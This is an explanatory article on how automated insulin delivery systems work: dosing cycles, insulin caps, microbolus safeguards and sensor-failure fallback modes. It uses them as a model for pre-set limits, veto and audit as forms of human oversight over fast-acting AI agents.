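# Bounded autonomy when human approval is too slow: artificial pancreas systems and fast-acting AI agents

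## When is human approval too slow, and what does an artificial pancreas do instead?

An artificial pancreas, also called automated insulin delivery, combines a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump to adjust a person's insulin without anyone approving each dose. People with type 1 diabetes wear the system all the time, including while they sleep. Designers of AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools or machines) now also have to keep an automatic system safe when a person cannot check each action before it happens.

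### Type 1 diabetes and the parts of the system

Insulin is the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. A healthy pancreas releases a little all the time and more at meals. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system has destroyed the cells that make insulin, so the person has to take it by injection or through a pump. Treatment copies the healthy pattern. A pump delivers a slow background flow, called the basal rate and measured in units per hour, to cover needs between meals. A single larger dose, called a bolus, covers a meal or brings down high glucose.

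Too little insulin and too much are both dangerous, on different timescales. Too little leaves glucose high (hyperglycaemia), which damages large and small blood vessels over years. A severe shortage can also cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, much sooner. Too much insulin drives glucose low (hypoglycaemia), and because the brain depends on glucose, a bad episode can cause seizures or unconsciousness. Clinicians grade these lows on a three-level scale, described in *Factors Associated With Progression From Level 1 to Level 2 Sensor‐Detected Hypoglycaemia* (Koutroukas, Tziannou and colleagues, 2026). Level 1, below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL), is an alert. Level 2, below 3.0 mmol/L (54 mg/dL), is clinically important. At level 3, the person's thinking is so impaired that someone else has to help. Most people with type 1 diabetes miss their recommended glucose targets,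 which Templer (2022), in *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, attributes to the risk of lows and the work of measuring and adjusting all day.

A diagram from the US regulator, the FDA, divides the artificial pancreas into four parts. A continuous glucose monitor estimates glucose under the skin, usually every five minutes. An algorithm uses the readings to calculate a dose, and a pump delivers it. The fourth part is the patient, whose glucose changes in response and is measured again. The first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, reached the market in 2016. It gave or withheld insulin automatically, but users still had to request insulin for meals, the FDA explained at the time. Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop. Automated delivery is now standard care, and guidelines recommend it for everyone with insulin-deficient diabetes, according to *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5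 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults*, a trial report from August 2026.

### One five-minute cycle

Manufacturers publish little about their algorithms. The clearest account of a cycle comes from OpenAPS, an open-source design for people building their own system from existing pumps and sensors.

The software reads the latest glucose value from the sensor. It then queries the pump for its settings and recent doses, and works out the insulin on board, meaning insulin already delivered that has not yet finished acting. From these it makes a forecast:

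*eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × insulin on board)*

Insulin sensitivity is how much one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. If someone is at 180 mg/dL, with a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit and 1 unit of insulin on board, the forecast is 130 mg/dL. With a target of 100, that is 30 mg/dL too high, and correcting it takes another 0.6 units. The original OpenAPS algorithm spreads the correction over 30 minutes as a temporary basal rate, so the pump would run 1.2 units per hour above its normal setting, if the delivery caps allow it. When the forecast is below target, the algorithm sets the rate below normal, down to zero if necessary.

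OpenAPS sends the command, checks that the pump acknowledged it, and queries the pump again to confirm that the new rate is running. Five minutes later, a new reading arrives and OpenAPS repeats the calculation. If the previous rate no longer fits, OpenAPS cancels or replaces it.

More advanced versions also correct the forecast using recent readings. Suppose that over the last fifteen minutes glucose fell 12 mg/dL less than expected from the insulin on board. The software raises the forecast by about 12 mg/dL, on the assumption that whatever caused the gap will continue for a while. This lets it react to food that nobody entered, but only once the food has begun to affect the readings.

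Commercial algorithms calculate insulin delivery in different ways. Templer describes some that simulate how the user's metabolism will behave, some that respond to the size, duration and speed of glucose's departure from target, and a few that apply rules based on how diabetes clinicians reason. But they adjust delivery at similar intervals. The widely used Omnipod 5, for example, does so every five minutes based on current and predicted glucose, according to *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*.

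One cycle every five minutes makes 288 cycles a day, about 96 of them during eight hours of sleep. Each cycle involves a decision about insulin, though in many the decision is not to send the pump a new command.

### Three ways in which approval fails

Per-action approval requires a person to accept each action before the system carries it out. People who call this "too slow" may mean any of three things. The decision window, the time within which an action must happen to be useful, may be shorter than the time a person needs to review the action. There may be too many decisions for a person to review, even when each one leaves plenty of time. Or the person may be absent or asleep.

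Insulin under the skin works slowly, so a short decision window is not the main difficulty for an artificial pancreas. In *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes*, Ruan, Thabit and colleagues (2017) fitted a metabolic model to data from 32 adults who used a closed-loop system at home for twelve weeks. They found that insulin took 79 minutes on average to reach its peak effect. Earlier laboratory studies with larger doses found 90 to 100 minutes. Templer gives 40 to 60 minutes, with some action lasting up to four to six hours. On any of these figures, a delay of a minute or two while somebody reads a screen makes very little difference to glucose.

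People can approve each insulin adjustment before it happens, and some do. AAPS, an open-source Android app that uses the OpenAPS algorithms, has an "open loop" mode in which it proposes a temporary basal rate, with a duration and a reason, and does nothing until the user presses a button. In "closed loop" mode it makes the same kind of evaluation but acts without approval, within set limits. New users have to start in open loop and complete a series of learning objectives before the app lets them switch to closed loop. The review *Diabetes Technology* describes two randomised hospital trials from 2008 to 2011 in which study staff passed every sensor reading to the controller by hand and typed in every pump command.

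That was workable for a short trial with staff on duty, but at home there would be too many decisions to review. If each review took one minute, 288 of them would take almost five hours a day, and people would probably stop reading the suggestions properly before the end of the first week. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, expects reviewers' attention to decline in the same way in security work. Ghanem predicts that at high volume people will catch more errors by auditing a sample of well-bounded automatic actions than by approving every action. This fits older research on complacency among people who monitor machines, but Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis and does not test it.

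Sleep is a harder obstacle because a low may not wake the person. In *Defective Awakening Response to Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Patients with Type 1 Diabetes* (2007), Schultes, Jauch-Chara and colleagues infused insulin into sleeping volunteers, lowering their glucose over about an hour to 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL), well into level 2. Ten of the 16 healthy volunteers woke up, but only one of the 16 with type 1 diabetes did. The study was small, and the researchers restored glucose as soon as it reached its lowest point, so some of the sleepers might have woken later. Lows during sleep also tended to be more severe in a ten-week study of daily life by Koutroukas and colleagues, which followed people with type 1 and insulin-treated type 2 diabetes who did not use automated delivery. For the typical participant, 21% of lows during sleep reached level 2, compared with 11% of lows while awake, though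 the difference did not appear in every subgroup. An earlier monitoring study, summarised in *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, found lows on 8.5% of nights, lasting 81 minutes on average. Patients and their families failed to notice almost half of them.

Glucose monitors have alarms, which help but also disrupt sleep. About 70% of parents and carers of children who use a monitor rated their own sleep as fairly bad or very bad, according to *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review from December 2025. Those families were responding to occasional alarms, whereas requiring approval in every cycle would mean 96 interruptions a night.

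Insulin's slowness is also a drawback. Insulin delivered at midnight may still be lowering glucose at four in the morning, and it can't be removed, so stopping the pump when glucose is already low comes rather late. In 2009 Medtronic began selling a pump that suspended insulin once glucose crossed a low threshold, without confirmation from the user. By 2015 it had one that stopped delivery when a low was predicted. Templer reports that both kinds reduced lows at night. The first insulin decision that manufacturers automated was therefore the decision to withhold it, which is also the one a sleeping person is least able to make.

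### Time-criticality as a ratio

Ghanem offers a simple measure for the case of the short decision window:

*time-criticality = decision window ÷ time a competent person needs for review*

Above 1, there is time to ask. Below 1, approval cannot arrive before the action has lost its point, and the designer has to choose between letting the system act alone within bounds and not automating the action at all. (The name is slightly awkward, since the most time-critical actions have the lowest ratios.)

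AAPS provides an example of a ratio above 1. In open loop, it discards any suggestion older than about nine minutes and tells the user to wait for the next one. If a practised user needs one minute to check the glucose trend and the proposed rate, the ratio is about 9. The ratio can fall below 1 in one of Ghanem's security cases, where an intruder is copying data from a computer. If the copying will finish in 30 seconds and an analyst needs five minutes to be sure that the traffic is malicious, the ratio is 0.1, and the data will be gone before anyone approves disconnecting the computer from the network.

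A ratio above 1 is not enough to make per-action approval sensible. The AAPS user's ratio stays at 9 however many suggestions arrive in a day, which is why Ghanem lists volume as a separate reason for allowing more autonomy. The definition also doesn't account for a competent reviewer who is asleep. Designers can fix that by including the time it takes to reach the reviewer in the review time. If the AAPS user needs ten minutes to wake up and find the phone, the full review takes eleven minutes and the ratio drops from 9 to about 0.8, even though the drug and the software are the same as they were at noon. Missing a single suggestion would still do little harm, because another follows in five minutes, but a sleeping user misses all of them.

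### Approval, supervision and envelopes

Ghanem attributes much of the argument about "human oversight" to people using the phrase for two different arrangements. In one, a person approves each action before it happens. In the other, which Ghanem calls bounded autonomy, an accountable person sets limits in advance, someone can veto actions in real time, and some actions are audited afterwards.

A veto and limits set in advance require different things of people. Under supervision with a veto, the system acts unless somebody stops it. The supervisor does not have to approve every action, but the veto protects people only if the supervisor is watching and can recognise a mistake in time. A pre-authorised envelope is a bounded class of actions that a person approves in advance and the system may then take alone. Nobody has to be present when the system acts, but the person setting the bounds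 has to judge well without knowing exactly what will happen.

During the day, an artificial pancreas relies on both the user's veto and the envelope. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a worked example for a framework of human oversight. Clinicians prescribe and configure the system and review its data, typically every quarter. The user can override a suggestion, change a target or switch to manual mode, in which the pump runs on settings and doses that a person has chosen. The paper describes the user's monitoring as continuous and in real time, which seems too generous because it also notes that these systems often run while the user sleeps. During sleep, the user depends on the envelope unless an alarm wakes somebody who can use the veto.

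Insulin dosing also fits poorly with the usual condition for such an envelope. Ghanem says the actions inside it should be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and warns that physical systems, whose actions often can't be undone, need separate treatment. Nobody can reverse a dose of insulin. To offset it, the user can only eat carbohydrate and the system can only withhold later insulin, so the envelope has to keep doses small enough for these measures to work.

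Artificial pancreas systems use three patterns instead of waiting for human approval of each dose. Hard limits cap how much insulin the pump can deliver, whatever the algorithm calculates. Fallback modes switch the system to simpler, more restricted operation when its data is no longer reliable. Small human inputs, above all meal announcements, give the algorithm information that the sensor would pick up too late.

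## How do hard limits keep automatic insulin doses survivable?

Most hard limits in an artificial pancreas are caps on insulin that the dosing algorithm cannot raise. They don't prevent wrong doses caused by a sensor error or software bug, but they should keep those doses small enough for the person to recover, usually by eating something.

The OpenAPS reference design explains the limits in the project's original algorithm, oref0, and its later extension, oref1. The developers set oref0's limits when the system was new and untested, to keep it safe if communication with the pump failed or a bug made the software send the same command repeatedly.

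### Commands that are safe to repeat and safe to lose

The simplest of these limits is that oref0 cannot give a bolus. Insulin pumps restrict the size of each bolus, but they generally have no effective limit on how often boluses can be given. If oref0 could give boluses, a fault that made it order 2 units every five minutes could deliver a potentially fatal 24 units in an hour without any bolus exceeding the pump's size limit.

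Instead, oref0 works only through temporary basal rates. Unlike a bolus, which delivers a fixed amount of insulin, a temporary rate sets how fast the pump delivers it. If the software sends the command "3 units per hour for 30 minutes" twelve times in an hour, the pump runs at 3 units per hour and delivers 3 units. Each repeat only extends the setting by a few minutes. A temporary basal command is therefore nearly idempotent, a programmers' term for a command that has the same effect whether it is carried out once or many times.

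The 30-minute duration covers the opposite fault, in which commands stop arriving. OpenAPS runs on hardware outside the pump, so the two can lose contact at any time. If they do, the current temporary rate expires and the pump returns to the scheduled basal rate that the user and their clinic chose, even if nobody notices the failure. The algorithm also has to choose each rate as if it were the last it could send, so that if the pump runs that rate to completion and then resumes the schedule, the user has the best possible chance of staying in range without further help from the software or food.

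Expiry has a drawback when the software has turned insulin off. If an oref0 pump loses contact with the software while glucose is low, it resumes scheduled insulin delivery within 30 minutes, whether or not glucose has recovered.

Another constraint keeps the algorithm from counteracting doses that the user gives. Just after a meal bolus, the insulin on board is large and the food has not yet raised glucose, so the forecast is very low. An algorithm that acted on this forecast would cut the basal rate and undo part of the meal dose. To avoid this, oref0 waits a while after a bolus before acting on the forecast, unless glucose falls below the suspension threshold or moves in a way that the bolus and the meal don't explain.

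### A rate that food can offset

The temporary rate also has a ceiling, which OpenAPS sets so that the user can always counteract the extra insulin with fast-acting carbohydrate. People with type 1 diabetes already do this every day or two for other reasons. The ceiling is the lowest of three numbers:

*maximum temporary rate = min (pump's maximum rate, 3 × highest scheduled rate of the day, 4 × current scheduled rate)*

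Suppose the pump's maximum is 3 units per hour, the highest scheduled rate is 1.3 and the current scheduled rate is 1.1. Three times the highest rate is 3.9 and four times the current rate is 4.4, so the pump's maximum is the lowest limit and sets the ceiling. A 30-minute command at that ceiling delivers 1.9 units per hour more than scheduled, or 0.95 extra units in total. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the extra insulin lowers it by 38 mg/dL. If one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, 9.5 grams will offset the extra insulin. A July 2026 guide from ADCES, an American association of diabetes educators, recommends 5 to 10 grams for treating a mild low on an automated system. An ordinary treatment for a low can therefore roughly offset the most extra insulin that one command can add.

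The three limits guard against different mistakes. The pump enforces its own maximum and ignores any command for a higher rate, so that limit holds even if the OpenAPS software is faulty. The software enforces the two multiples. OpenAPS's *Going beyond low glucose suspend mode* explains that the limit of four times the current rate exists because new users may set the pump's maximum much too high before they understand the algorithm. This limit also lowers the ceiling at hours when the person needs little insulin. If the scheduled rate in the example fell to 0.6 units per hour overnight, the ceiling would drop to 2.4. Neither multiple helps much if the scheduled rates are far too high, because both multiples rise with them.

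### Why the rate cap needs a second cap

A rate cap limits one command, but the algorithm can renew the command every five minutes. Suppose a faulty sensor shows high glucose for three hours while the true value is normal. Running at the ceiling in the example, but never above it, the pump would deliver 5.7 units more than scheduled. Once it had all acted, that insulin would lower glucose by 228 mg/dL, and the user would need 57 grams of carbohydrate to offset it.

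OpenAPS therefore also caps insulin on board, which it calculates as a net figure. Delivery above the scheduled basal rate adds to the figure and delivery below it subtracts, so the figure can be negative after a suspension. In oref0, the cap is called max IOB and limits how far automatic delivery can raise the net figure above the insulin from the user's own boluses. At the cap, oref0 stops setting high temporary rates, however high the glucose reading is.

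The project's rule of thumb is to set max IOB no higher than three times the highest basal rate, or 3.9 units in the example. The automatic insulin still to act could then lower glucose by at most 156 mg/dL, which 39 grams of carbohydrate would offset. That drop is four times what a single command at the ceiling could cause and a lot to deal with in the middle of the night, but it is much less than an uncapped sequence of commands could cause. Because the cap covers only insulin that has yet to act, the algorithm can replace earlier doses as they wear off, so a sensor that stays wrong for long enough can still cause a severe low.

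Max IOB is zero by default. At this setting, OpenAPS can withhold insulin when it predicts a low and later make up for what it withheld, but it cannot add insulin to bring down high glucose. The project tells users to watch the system in this mode for several days before raising the cap. If they run the setup script again, the value resets to zero.

The developers justify the cap by the limits of what the algorithm can handle, as well as by the need to limit the dose. If someone repeatedly needs temporary rates high enough to reach the cap, they say, the scheduled rates are wrong, or the person has missed a meal bolus, is ill, or has some other problem that calls for manual intervention. More insulin from the algorithm might lower blood glucose for a while and make the cause harder to see.

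According to the reference design, these constraints have also made the system very robust to incorrect pump settings and bad sensor data. The developers base this on their own experience and give no figures, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, since none of the caps depends on the sensor being right.

### How oref1 brought boluses back

The rate cap makes oref0 nearly useless as a substitute for a meal bolus. If one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, a 60-gram meal needs 6 units. At 1.9 units per hour above the scheduled rate, the pump would take over three hours to deliver them. The developers wanted the system to do more at mealtimes, and because insulin acts slowly, the system had to deliver it sooner.

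Their solution in oref1 was the "super microbolus", a small version of a technique that some pump users already apply by hand. Diabettech's *Understanding SMB and oref1* describes the full-sized version as borrowing basal insulin from the future: the user takes a larger bolus now and turns the background flow down afterwards. Since this brings back the danger of repeated boluses, oref1 goes through a series of checks every time:

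1. It reads the level in the pump's insulin reservoir and then the full history of recent doses.
2. It calculates how much insulin the user needs, and how long the basal rate would have to stay at zero to bring glucose back into range if no more carbohydrate reached the blood.
3. It sets that zero rate, if one is necessary, and confirms that the pump is running it for the right length of time.
4. Immediately before dosing, it checks that the pump is not already giving a bolus and reads the reservoir again.
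5. It delivers no more than one third of the insulin needed.

Because oref1 sets the zero rate before giving the microbolus, a connection lost after the microbolus leaves the user with a small bolus and no background flow. If oref1 gave the bolus first, the same failure could leave the user with both the bolus and the background flow. The reservoir level is physical evidence of what the pump has delivered. If it has dropped since the calculation, something else has given insulin and the recommendation is out of date.

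Some people run more than one controller with the same pump. Checks alone cannot prevent double dosing, because two controllers can both find the pump idle and then both order a bolus (a race condition). The one-third rule keeps the combined dose tolerable. If the user needs 1.5 units, each controller gives 0.5 and together they deliver 1 unit, leaving the rest for the next cycle, when both can detect what was delivered. The rule works without coordination between the controllers, but OpenAPS's *oref1 (super advanced features)* still tells users to install software that recognises microboluses on every controller before enabling them on any.

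The project later relaxed the rule, and a newer version of the same page allows half of the need in one microbolus, as does AAPS. Two controllers acting at once could then deliver all of the 1.5 units. That is still no more than the algorithm calculated, but it leaves no margin if the calculation was too high. The larger microboluses do deliver insulin faster. If the need stays constant and no other limit applies, three microboluses over ten minutes deliver about 70% of it under the one-third rule and 88% under the one-half rule. A 30-minute temporary rate would have delivered 33% by then.

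Two other limits apply to each microbolus. It cannot exceed the room left under max IOB or the insulin that the current basal rate would deliver in 30 minutes. At 1.1 units per hour, the second limit is 0.55 units, enough to lower glucose by 22 mg/dL. Stopping basal insulin for half an hour cancels out that dose. AAPS lets experienced users extend the 30 minutes, with a recommended maximum of 90, because beyond that a zero rate might not compensate for falling glucose.

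Too much insulin in oref0 has to be corrected with food, so someone has to be awake to eat it. oref1 can instead withhold basal insulin that the pump has not yet delivered, even while everyone is asleep. Even so, the original version of oref1 switched microboluses off once the carbohydrate from a meal had been absorbed, and returned to oref0's behaviour overnight. AAPS now lets users leave them on all the time, but only with glucose sensors that its developers consider reliable, because noisy readings can look like a rapid rise in glucose.

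### Ceilings in AAPS and in commercial systems

AAPS (AndroidAPS) has another set of limits written into the app. Users choose their own maximum basal rate and maximum insulin on board (IOB), but the app rejects values above a fixed ceiling for the type of patient. The current AAPS documentation lists these ceilings, and an older page, AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features*, lists the ceilings for a single bolus.

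| Patient type | Basal rate (units per hour) | Insulin on board, with microboluses (units) | Single bolus (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Teenager | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Adult | 10 | 22 | 17 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 12 | 30 | 25 |
| Pregnant | 25 | 70 | 60 |

These ceilings will catch gross errors, such as an adult typing 30 units per hour instead of 3.0, but they are too loose to make every dose beneath them survivable. At 10 grams per unit, an adult with 22 units on board would need 220 grams of carbohydrate to offset them. Some of that insulin would normally be a meal bolus covered by food, but most of the protection still comes from the lower limits that users set for themselves. AAPS suggests a max IOB equal to the average meal bolus plus three times the highest basal rate. For someone who takes 6 units at a typical meal and has a highest basal rate of 1.3 units per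 hour, that is 9.9 units, less than half the adult ceiling.

Commercial systems also cap insulin, but they don't all cap the same quantity. Omnipod 5 gives no automatic boluses as such, but it can raise background delivery to four times a baseline called the adaptive rate. According to Omnipod, this rate assumes that basal needs are about half the user's total daily insulin. A person who uses 50 units a day therefore gets an adaptive rate of about 1 unit per hour and a ceiling of a little over 4. The system restricts delivery more tightly on the first Pod (the disposable pump, which lasts up to three days), when it has no history to work from. After that, it recalculates the adaptive rate at every Pod change, and the user's maximum basal setting no longer affects automatic delivery.

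The multiple of four stays fixed while the number it multiplies changes with the user's insulin use. If the user receives more insulin this week, the ceiling will be higher next week, which allows for growth, puberty or weight gain without reprogramming the pump. The algorithm's own deliveries therefore affect its future limit, although it cannot raise the limit from one cycle to the next. The ceiling can also become too low. Omnipod warns that skipping meal boluses may cause the system to underestimate a user's insulin needs. If the recorded total fell from 50 units a day to 40, the ceiling would drop from about 4.2 units per hour to 3.3, quite possibly while glucose was high.

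In the twiist system, the user sets a maximum basal rate that also limits the algorithm. ADCES lists a recommended setting of five times the user's highest basal rate. For a highest rate of 1.3 units per hour, that is 6.5 units per hour, compared with 3.9 under OpenAPS's multiple of three. Both multiples are rules of thumb and aren't based on how much insulin a particular person could survive. A user who is very sensitive to insulin would need to calculate that separately.

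Control-IQ, the algorithm in Tandem's pumps, limits automatic correction boluses to one an hour and gives one only if it predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL in 30 minutes. According to the German Diabetes Society's *Tandem t slimX2 with Control IQ* (2022), it delivers 60% of the calculated correction, up to 6 units, and waits an hour after any bolus the user gives. If the forecast is 260 mg/dL, the target 110 and the sensitivity 40 mg/dL per unit, with no insulin on board, the full correction is 3.75 units and Control-IQ gives 2.25. The withheld 40% serves the same purpose as the part oref1 holds back, but Control-IQ must wait an hour before giving another correction. It can still adjust the basal rate during that hour.

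Medtronic's MiniMed 780G can give a correction every five minutes, so it needs a limit on the total insulin those corrections deliver. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, reports a maximum of 8% of the total daily dose in 45 minutes, or 4 units for someone who uses 50 units a day. The pump also estimates whether a correction would take glucose below 79 mg/dL in the next two hours. That check can fail if the forecast is wrong, but the 8% limit still applies.

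### Why the default is to withhold insulin

All these ceilings limit how much insulin the systems can add, but the systems have much more freedom to reduce it. OpenAPS has a low-glucose suspension threshold, by default 30 mg/dL below the target range. When glucose falls below that threshold, OpenAPS sets the basal rate to zero for 30 minutes and keeps renewing the command until glucose starts to rise. Neither a cap on insulin on board nor the forecast can prevent this. Control-IQ reduces basal insulin when it predicts glucose below 112.5 mg/dL and stops it when it predicts glucose below 70 mg/dL, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Impact of Treatment Values on Control-IQ Technology* (2023).

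Withholding insulin is the safer default because low glucose does harm sooner than high glucose, and because the pump can add insulin later but cannot remove it. Delivery also cannot fall below zero, which limits how much insulin a suspension can wrongly withhold in a given time. In the running example, half an hour at zero withholds 0.55 units and leaves glucose 22 mg/dL higher than it would have been. Mistakenly delivering insulin at the maximum allowed rate for half an hour leaves it 38 mg/dL lower.

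A common sensor fault occurs when someone sleeps on their sensor. The pressure restricts blood flow around it, and the reading can drop sharply. The system may then stop insulin for a low that does not exist. When the person rolls over, the reading recovers and the system resumes delivery, with little harm done. A false high of the same size and length would be more dangerous because the system could deliver insulin the person does not need, so the caps limit how much insulin it can give.

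If glucose is rising but the forecast is below target, or falling but the forecast is above target, OpenAPS cancels any temporary rate and lets the scheduled flow continue. It sets the rate to zero when there is danger, but doing the same for conflicting evidence would leave the user without insulin every time the data was ambiguous.

That would add up, because a suspension is safe only while it is short. In the example, three hours at zero delivery withholds 3.3 units, which by the same arithmetic leaves glucose 132 mg/dL higher. A more serious risk, which the arithmetic leaves out, is ketoacidosis. Pumps deliver only rapid-acting insulin, so a long enough gap can lead to ketoacidosis because there is no slower insulin in the background to take over. A blocked or detached infusion set has the same effect, even while the pump reports normal delivery. ADCES advises users to check for ketones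 and replace the set if glucose stays high without explanation, for example above 300 mg/dL for more than two hours. Omnipod 5 sounds an alarm after a prolonged suspension, since by then a person needs to find out what is wrong.

The long suspensions in oref1 carry some of this risk. It can set the background insulin rate to zero for about two hours, which protects a sleeping user if the controller loses contact just after a microbolus. But if the system has overestimated the danger of low glucose and then loses contact, the user goes without background insulin for those two hours. At 1.1 units per hour, the user misses 2.2 units, equivalent to a rise of 88 mg/dL in glucose.

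### What tight limits cost

With max IOB at zero, OpenAPS protects well against lows but does not automatically treat highs. Each increase in the cap allows more treatment of highs but reduces the protection against lows. The oref1 documentation advises users whose glucose runs high after meals to check the logs to see whether max IOB is routinely blocking their microboluses. A large meal bolus can bring insulin on board up to the cap, leaving the algorithm unable to add more even if the user underestimated the meal.

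Clinicians loosen limits for the same reason. NHS Forth Valley's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026) recommends a stronger correction factor, which makes the system assume that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by less. The suggested value in mg/dL per unit is below 1,580 divided by total daily insulin, so someone who uses 50 units a day would set it below about 32. This makes correction boluses larger and relaxes the constraints on basal delivery. The guide presents it as a way to increase time in range (the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL) without significantly more time low.

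Omnipod has published figures that give some idea of how much caution reduces time in range, though they concern the glucose target and not a dose ceiling. In a simulated analysis, the company compared a target of 100 mg/dL with results from people using higher targets. Average time in range was 4.8 percentage points higher than with a target of 120, and 20.8 points higher than with 150. Time below 70 mg/dL was also higher, by 0.7 and 0.9 points respectively. Compared with 150, the most cautious target, the target of 100 meant about five more hours a day in range and 13 more minutes a day spent low. The company did not adjust for differences in users' other settings or in how often they gave boluses, so the true effect of the target may well be smaller. The hours and minutes also shouldn't be weighted equally, because a few minutes of severely low glucose can be worse than an afternoon of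 moderately high glucose.

Users can make up part of the shortfall with manual boluses, which a ceiling on automatic delivery does not usually prevent. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, notes that people on Omnipod 5 can generally achieve lower average glucose and more time in range if they give correction boluses more often. This keeps the larger doses under a person's control, but it also brings back some of the work that automation was supposed to remove, and users cannot do it while asleep.

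Other users try to get around the limit. The MiniMed 780G calculates the correction dose and doesn't let the user override it, so some people enter carbohydrate they don't intend to eat. ADCES warns against these "fake carbs" because they increase the risk of lows and make glucose more erratic. The limit on automatic corrections still works as designed, but the pump delivers the extra insulin as a meal bolus, and only the user could have known that the carbohydrate entry was false.

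## What happens when the system can no longer trust its data?

Caps on insulin limit the harm from a wrong glucose reading, but fallback modes are needed to stop the algorithm from using it. Some systems also switch themselves from automation to manual mode. This automatic exit keeps a faulty sensor from determining doses, but it leaves the next decision to someone who may be asleep. Two of the largest manufacturers have since cut back on these exits, mainly to make their systems easier to live with.

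### What sets off a fallback

Missing data is the easiest problem to detect. According to an older user guide for Insulet's Omnipod 5, the sensor and pump can lose contact when they are out of each other's line of sight on the body, when there is radio interference, or when a new sensor is still warming up. Short gaps matter little because insulin acts slowly, so several systems wait 15 or 20 minutes (three or four readings) before they change how they deliver insulin.

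Doubtful accuracy is harder to deal with, because a wrong reading can look normal. Insulet warns that errors in either direction can be fatal. The usual check is a fingerstick, which measures glucose in a drop of blood with a separate meter. In the home trials pooled in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015), participants took a fingerstick before the evening meal. If the sensor read more than 3 mmol/L (54 mg/dL) above the fingerstick, they recalibrated it before starting automation. The rule did not cover a sensor that read too low, presumably because a false high is more dangerous.

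Some sensor errors leave no sign that the software can detect. The drug hydroxyurea, a treatment for sickle cell disease and some cancers, can make a sensor read too high. In its review of the original Omnipod 5 algorithm, *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the FDA tells people who take hydroxyurea not to use the algorithm. The protection here is a warning on the label, which works only if the user or the clinic reads it.

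Another trigger is spending too long at maximum or minimum delivery. If the pump has been at its maximum for hours and the reading is still high, the sensor may be wrong, the infusion set may have come loose, or the person may have missed a meal bolus or become ill. If the pump has delivered nothing for a long time and the reading is still low, the sensor may be reading too low. The algorithm can detect that its doses aren't having the expected effect, but it usually can't identify the cause.

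Pump faults, such as a blocked tube, are the last common trigger. No dosing mode helps if insulin can't reach the body, so the pump sounds an alarm and a person has to fix the fault.

### What five current systems do

The July 2026 guide from ADCES compares the fallback rules of five systems sold in the United States.

| System | Trigger | What the pump delivers | Automatic exit to manual mode | How full automation returns |
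|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Lost sensor data, doubts about sensor accuracy, or maximum or minimum delivery | "Safe Basal": a basal rate from the algorithm that doesn't respond to glucose, with no automatic corrections | Yes, if the user doesn't enter a fingerstick before a countdown ends | After an exit, only when the user enters a fingerstick |
| Control-IQ | No sensor data for 20 minutes | Scheduled basal rates, with no automatic corrections | Yes, at 20 minutes | Automatically, when data returns |
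| Omnipod 5 | No sensor data for 20 minutes, or an alarm after a long suspension | "Automated: Limited": a basal rate from the algorithm that doesn't respond to glucose | Never | Automatically when data returns or, after the alarm, when the user clears it |
| twiist | No sensor data for more than 15 minutes | Scheduled basal rates, within 30 minutes | Yes | Automatically, when data returns |
| iLet | Lost contact with the sensor | Automated doses based on fingersticks that the user enters, for up to 72 hours, then no insulin | No manual mode exists | When the sensor reconnects |

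All of these systems except the iLet fall back in much the same way, to a steady background flow of insulin that does not adjust to glucose. Control-IQ and twiist take the rate from the schedule that the user and the clinic programmed, which may be months old, while the 780G and Omnipod 5 use a rate that the algorithm has calculated from recent insulin use. According to the FDA, the original Omnipod 5's fallback, called the Limited state, could deliver less than the programmed basal rate but not more.

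The last column of the table matters more for a sleeping user. Suppose the sensor signal drops out at 1 a.m. and returns at 3 a.m. A Control-IQ pump goes into manual mode at 1:20 and resumes automation at 3:00, and the user may never know. Omnipod 5 enters and leaves its Limited state at the same times. A 780G user who sleeps through the requests for a fingerstick may be in manual mode by 3:00 and will stay there until morning, even though the sensor is working again.

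Medtronic's rule makes sense when a sensor is giving wrong readings, because detecting the error takes an independent measurement, not more readings from the same sensor. But the 780G applies the rule after every exit to manual mode, including exits that began with a lost signal, where the signal's return solves the problem.

The iLet is unusual because it has no basal schedule or carbohydrate ratio chosen by a person to fall back on. The user enters a body weight at the start and the system learns the rest. When it loses the sensor, it prompts the user for occasional fingersticks and combines them with what it has stored about the user's basal needs. As long as the user keeps entering them, it automates all the insulin and still accepts meal announcements. This makes it the most capable fallback of the five, but it also requires the most work from the user and ends the most abruptly. After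 72 hours without a sensor, the pump stops delivering insulin altogether. The user then has to switch to injections, with the recent daily doses on the pump's screen as a guide, and ADCES calls a backup plan vital.

### The 90-minute limit on the MiniMed 670G

The 670G, the first commercial system, also had Safe Basal, but for only 90 minutes. If the user had not resolved the problem by then, the pump switched to manual mode. According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, certain alarms also ended automation, including those for high sensor glucose and blocked insulin flow.

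After 90 minutes in Safe Basal, the pump switched to manual mode, replacing the algorithm's fixed rate with the user's fixed schedule. A time limit seems prudent because a rate that doesn't respond to glucose becomes less suitable the longer it runs, but the user's schedule doesn't respond to glucose either. The pump then stayed in manual mode until the user restored automation. If the trouble began at 1 a.m. and nobody dealt with it, the pump was in manual mode from 2:30.

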